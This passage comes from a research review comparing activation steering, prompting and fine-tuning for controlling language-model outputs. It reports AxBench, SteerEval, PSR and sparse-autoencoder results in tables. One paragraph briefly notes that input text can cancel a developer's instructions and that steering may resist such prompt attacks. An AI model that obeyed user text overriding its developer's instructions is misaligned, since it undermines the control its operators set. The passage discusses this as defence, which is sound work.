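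The scale may understate the differences, since even the base Mistral model with no control scored 7.26. The human writer was only one person, the paper's first author. But the result doesn't depend on Mistral alone, because the best prompts for two other models, Falcon and MPT, also scored around 8, ahead of the control methods tested on those models.

Prompting was much weaker on exact counts. When prompted to, Mistral wrote exactly five words in 12% of attempts and never wrote exactly one noun. NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences 100% of the time, compared with 92% for prompting. Ashok and Póczos didn't test steering vectors, so their study shows only that prompting had overtaken the older methods that act on output probabilities.

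### AxBench

AxBench extended the comparison to steering vectors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. A language model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (R) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

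score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a vector that turns every answer into a string of concept words scores 0.

The benchmark also includes steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. If one feature responds mainly to text about baseball, adding it to the activations may make the model write about baseball. The SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled text, so no one has to collect examples for each concept, but someone has to work out what each feature means.

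| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The prompting baseline was stronger than the one-line instructions in several earlier studies because GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept. Prompting outperformed the steering methods, even though the researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and picked the one that worked best on half of the instructions.

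The runner-up, LoReFT, resembles both steering and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues list it as a fine-tuning method, but it keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a low-rank change to the model's activations. The result is therefore less discouraging for activation methods as a whole than for a single fixed vector.

The table also doesn't show how good fine-tuning can be. LoRA had only 72 example answers per concept and did slightly worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. The full fine-tuning average covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts. On Yelp, where researchers could train on hundreds of pairs or more, fine-tuning gave much better results.

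Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 grew with model size, mainly because the larger model was better at following the prompt. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close behind prompting at 0.698. Most of the concepts were far narrower than sentiment because they came from descriptions of SAE features.

### SteerEval

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which covers sentiment, personality and features of language such as redundancy. Within each of these three domains, the targets become more specific over three levels. For example, a first-level sentiment target is high enthusiasm. The second level requires a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third requires a particular word, such as "hooray".

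Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept. GPT-4.1-mini scored concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the three scores, as in AxBench. The table gives the sentiment results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Broad sentiment | Way of expressing it | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
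| Prompt, no examples | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| DiffMean | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |

On Gemma, a vector trained with RePS steered broad sentiment nearly as well as a three-example prompt, trailing it by 0.14 points. It expressed the sentiment more strongly, with a concept score of 3.27 against 2.97, but scored lower on relevance and fluency. The near tie seems to be specific to Gemma, since RePS trailed by 0.51 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B.

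DiffMean's failure on exact words is easier to explain. An instruction can name "hooray", and the model needs to write it only once. An average over whole answers probably contains little trace of a single word, and steering adds the same vector at every token. RePS is trained to make the complete answers more likely, including the required word, which may be why it did better. Prompting also failed sometimes, but Xu and colleagues found it far more stable than steering across the three levels.

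### Two replies from steering research

Heyman and Vandeputte argue that steering can match prompting if it copies what a prompt does to the activations. On the layer-20 concepts for Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version of their method, PSR, scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. On the 2B model, PSR scored 0.871 and prompting 0.731. PSR scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. A frontier model wrote the example answers for AxBench, so PSR could learn from better examples than the prompted Gemma models might have produced.

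Yang and colleagues found less support for this result in a wider test, where no activation method beat a model-written prompt without causing more side effects.

For personality traits such as flattery, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the text was as coherent as prompted text. PSR then scored 92.5 out of 100 for the trait on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 91.5 for prompting. On Llama 3.1 8B, PSR scored 96.4 and prompting 95.7. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5 7B, where PSR scored 83.9 and prompting 71.6. PSR can therefore outperform the prompting it imitates, perhaps because the researchers trained it only on the prompted answers that succeeded.

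The method had mixed results on a version of IFEval with 12 types of formatting instruction. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction. "PSR" is the all-layer version of the method, trained to reproduce the answers, and the combined method uses the single-layer version.

| Model | Prompt | PSR | Prompt and PSR |
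|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

PSR roughly matched prompting on three models and did much worse on Gemma 2 9B, where its answers were also less coherent. Part of the problem is that five of the 12 types include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections. One vector for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify how many to write. Without those types, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

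The last column shows that the two methods work well together. Combining them made every model follow more instructions. It lowered coherence by 2.4 to 6 points out of 100 on the three smaller models and hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that AxBench had judged SAE features by poor descriptions, which a language model had written. They instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by measuring how well a feature's activity predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

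On Gemma 2 9B, several forums produced features that steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But LoRA scored only about 0.6 on that model, and its score was for different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, which are simpler than the old descriptions, and it still outperformed steering. Selecting the best matches made the test easier, because it included only concepts that had a suitable feature, whereas AxBench requires a method to handle any concept it is given.

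The study makes a convincing case that bad labels explained much of the SAEs' poor performance. This finding doesn't make SAEs a good way to control a chatbot, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't claim it does. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in research.

### When a vector is the better tool

A capable chat model needs only an instruction to make a single review positive. A vector is more attractive when the strength has to vary smoothly. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished one-star from two-star reviews. A writing tool with a vector could offer a slider, but each value would still need testing, since the text can change abruptly or not at all as the strength rises. Yang and colleagues also see adjustable strength as a reason to keep using steering.

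Vectors are also practical when a service needs many variants of one model. Ten thousand vectors for Gemma 2 9B would take about 72 megabytes, compared with about 48 gigabytes for LoRA changes of the size assumed above and 180 terabytes for full copies. Prompts would take even less storage, but the model would have to process them again for each request or keep their keys and values in memory.

A vector can help when a model doesn't follow instructions reliably. This can happen with base models, as the poor results of prompting OPT on Yelp suggest, and with chat models when a user tries to cancel the developer's instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte note that text in the input can override a prompt, while steering may be more resistant to such attacks. The user's text can't remove the vector, although it can still push the answer in the opposite direction.

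The same vector can detect an attribute as well as produce it. In AxBench, DiffMean detected concepts with an AUC of 0.942 and ReFT-r1 with 0.938, compared with 0.929 for a language model that rated the text. Once the model has computed the activations, detection takes one dot product per token. A company could therefore monitor the tone of every answer without paying for a second model, and apply the vector only when the tone starts to drift.
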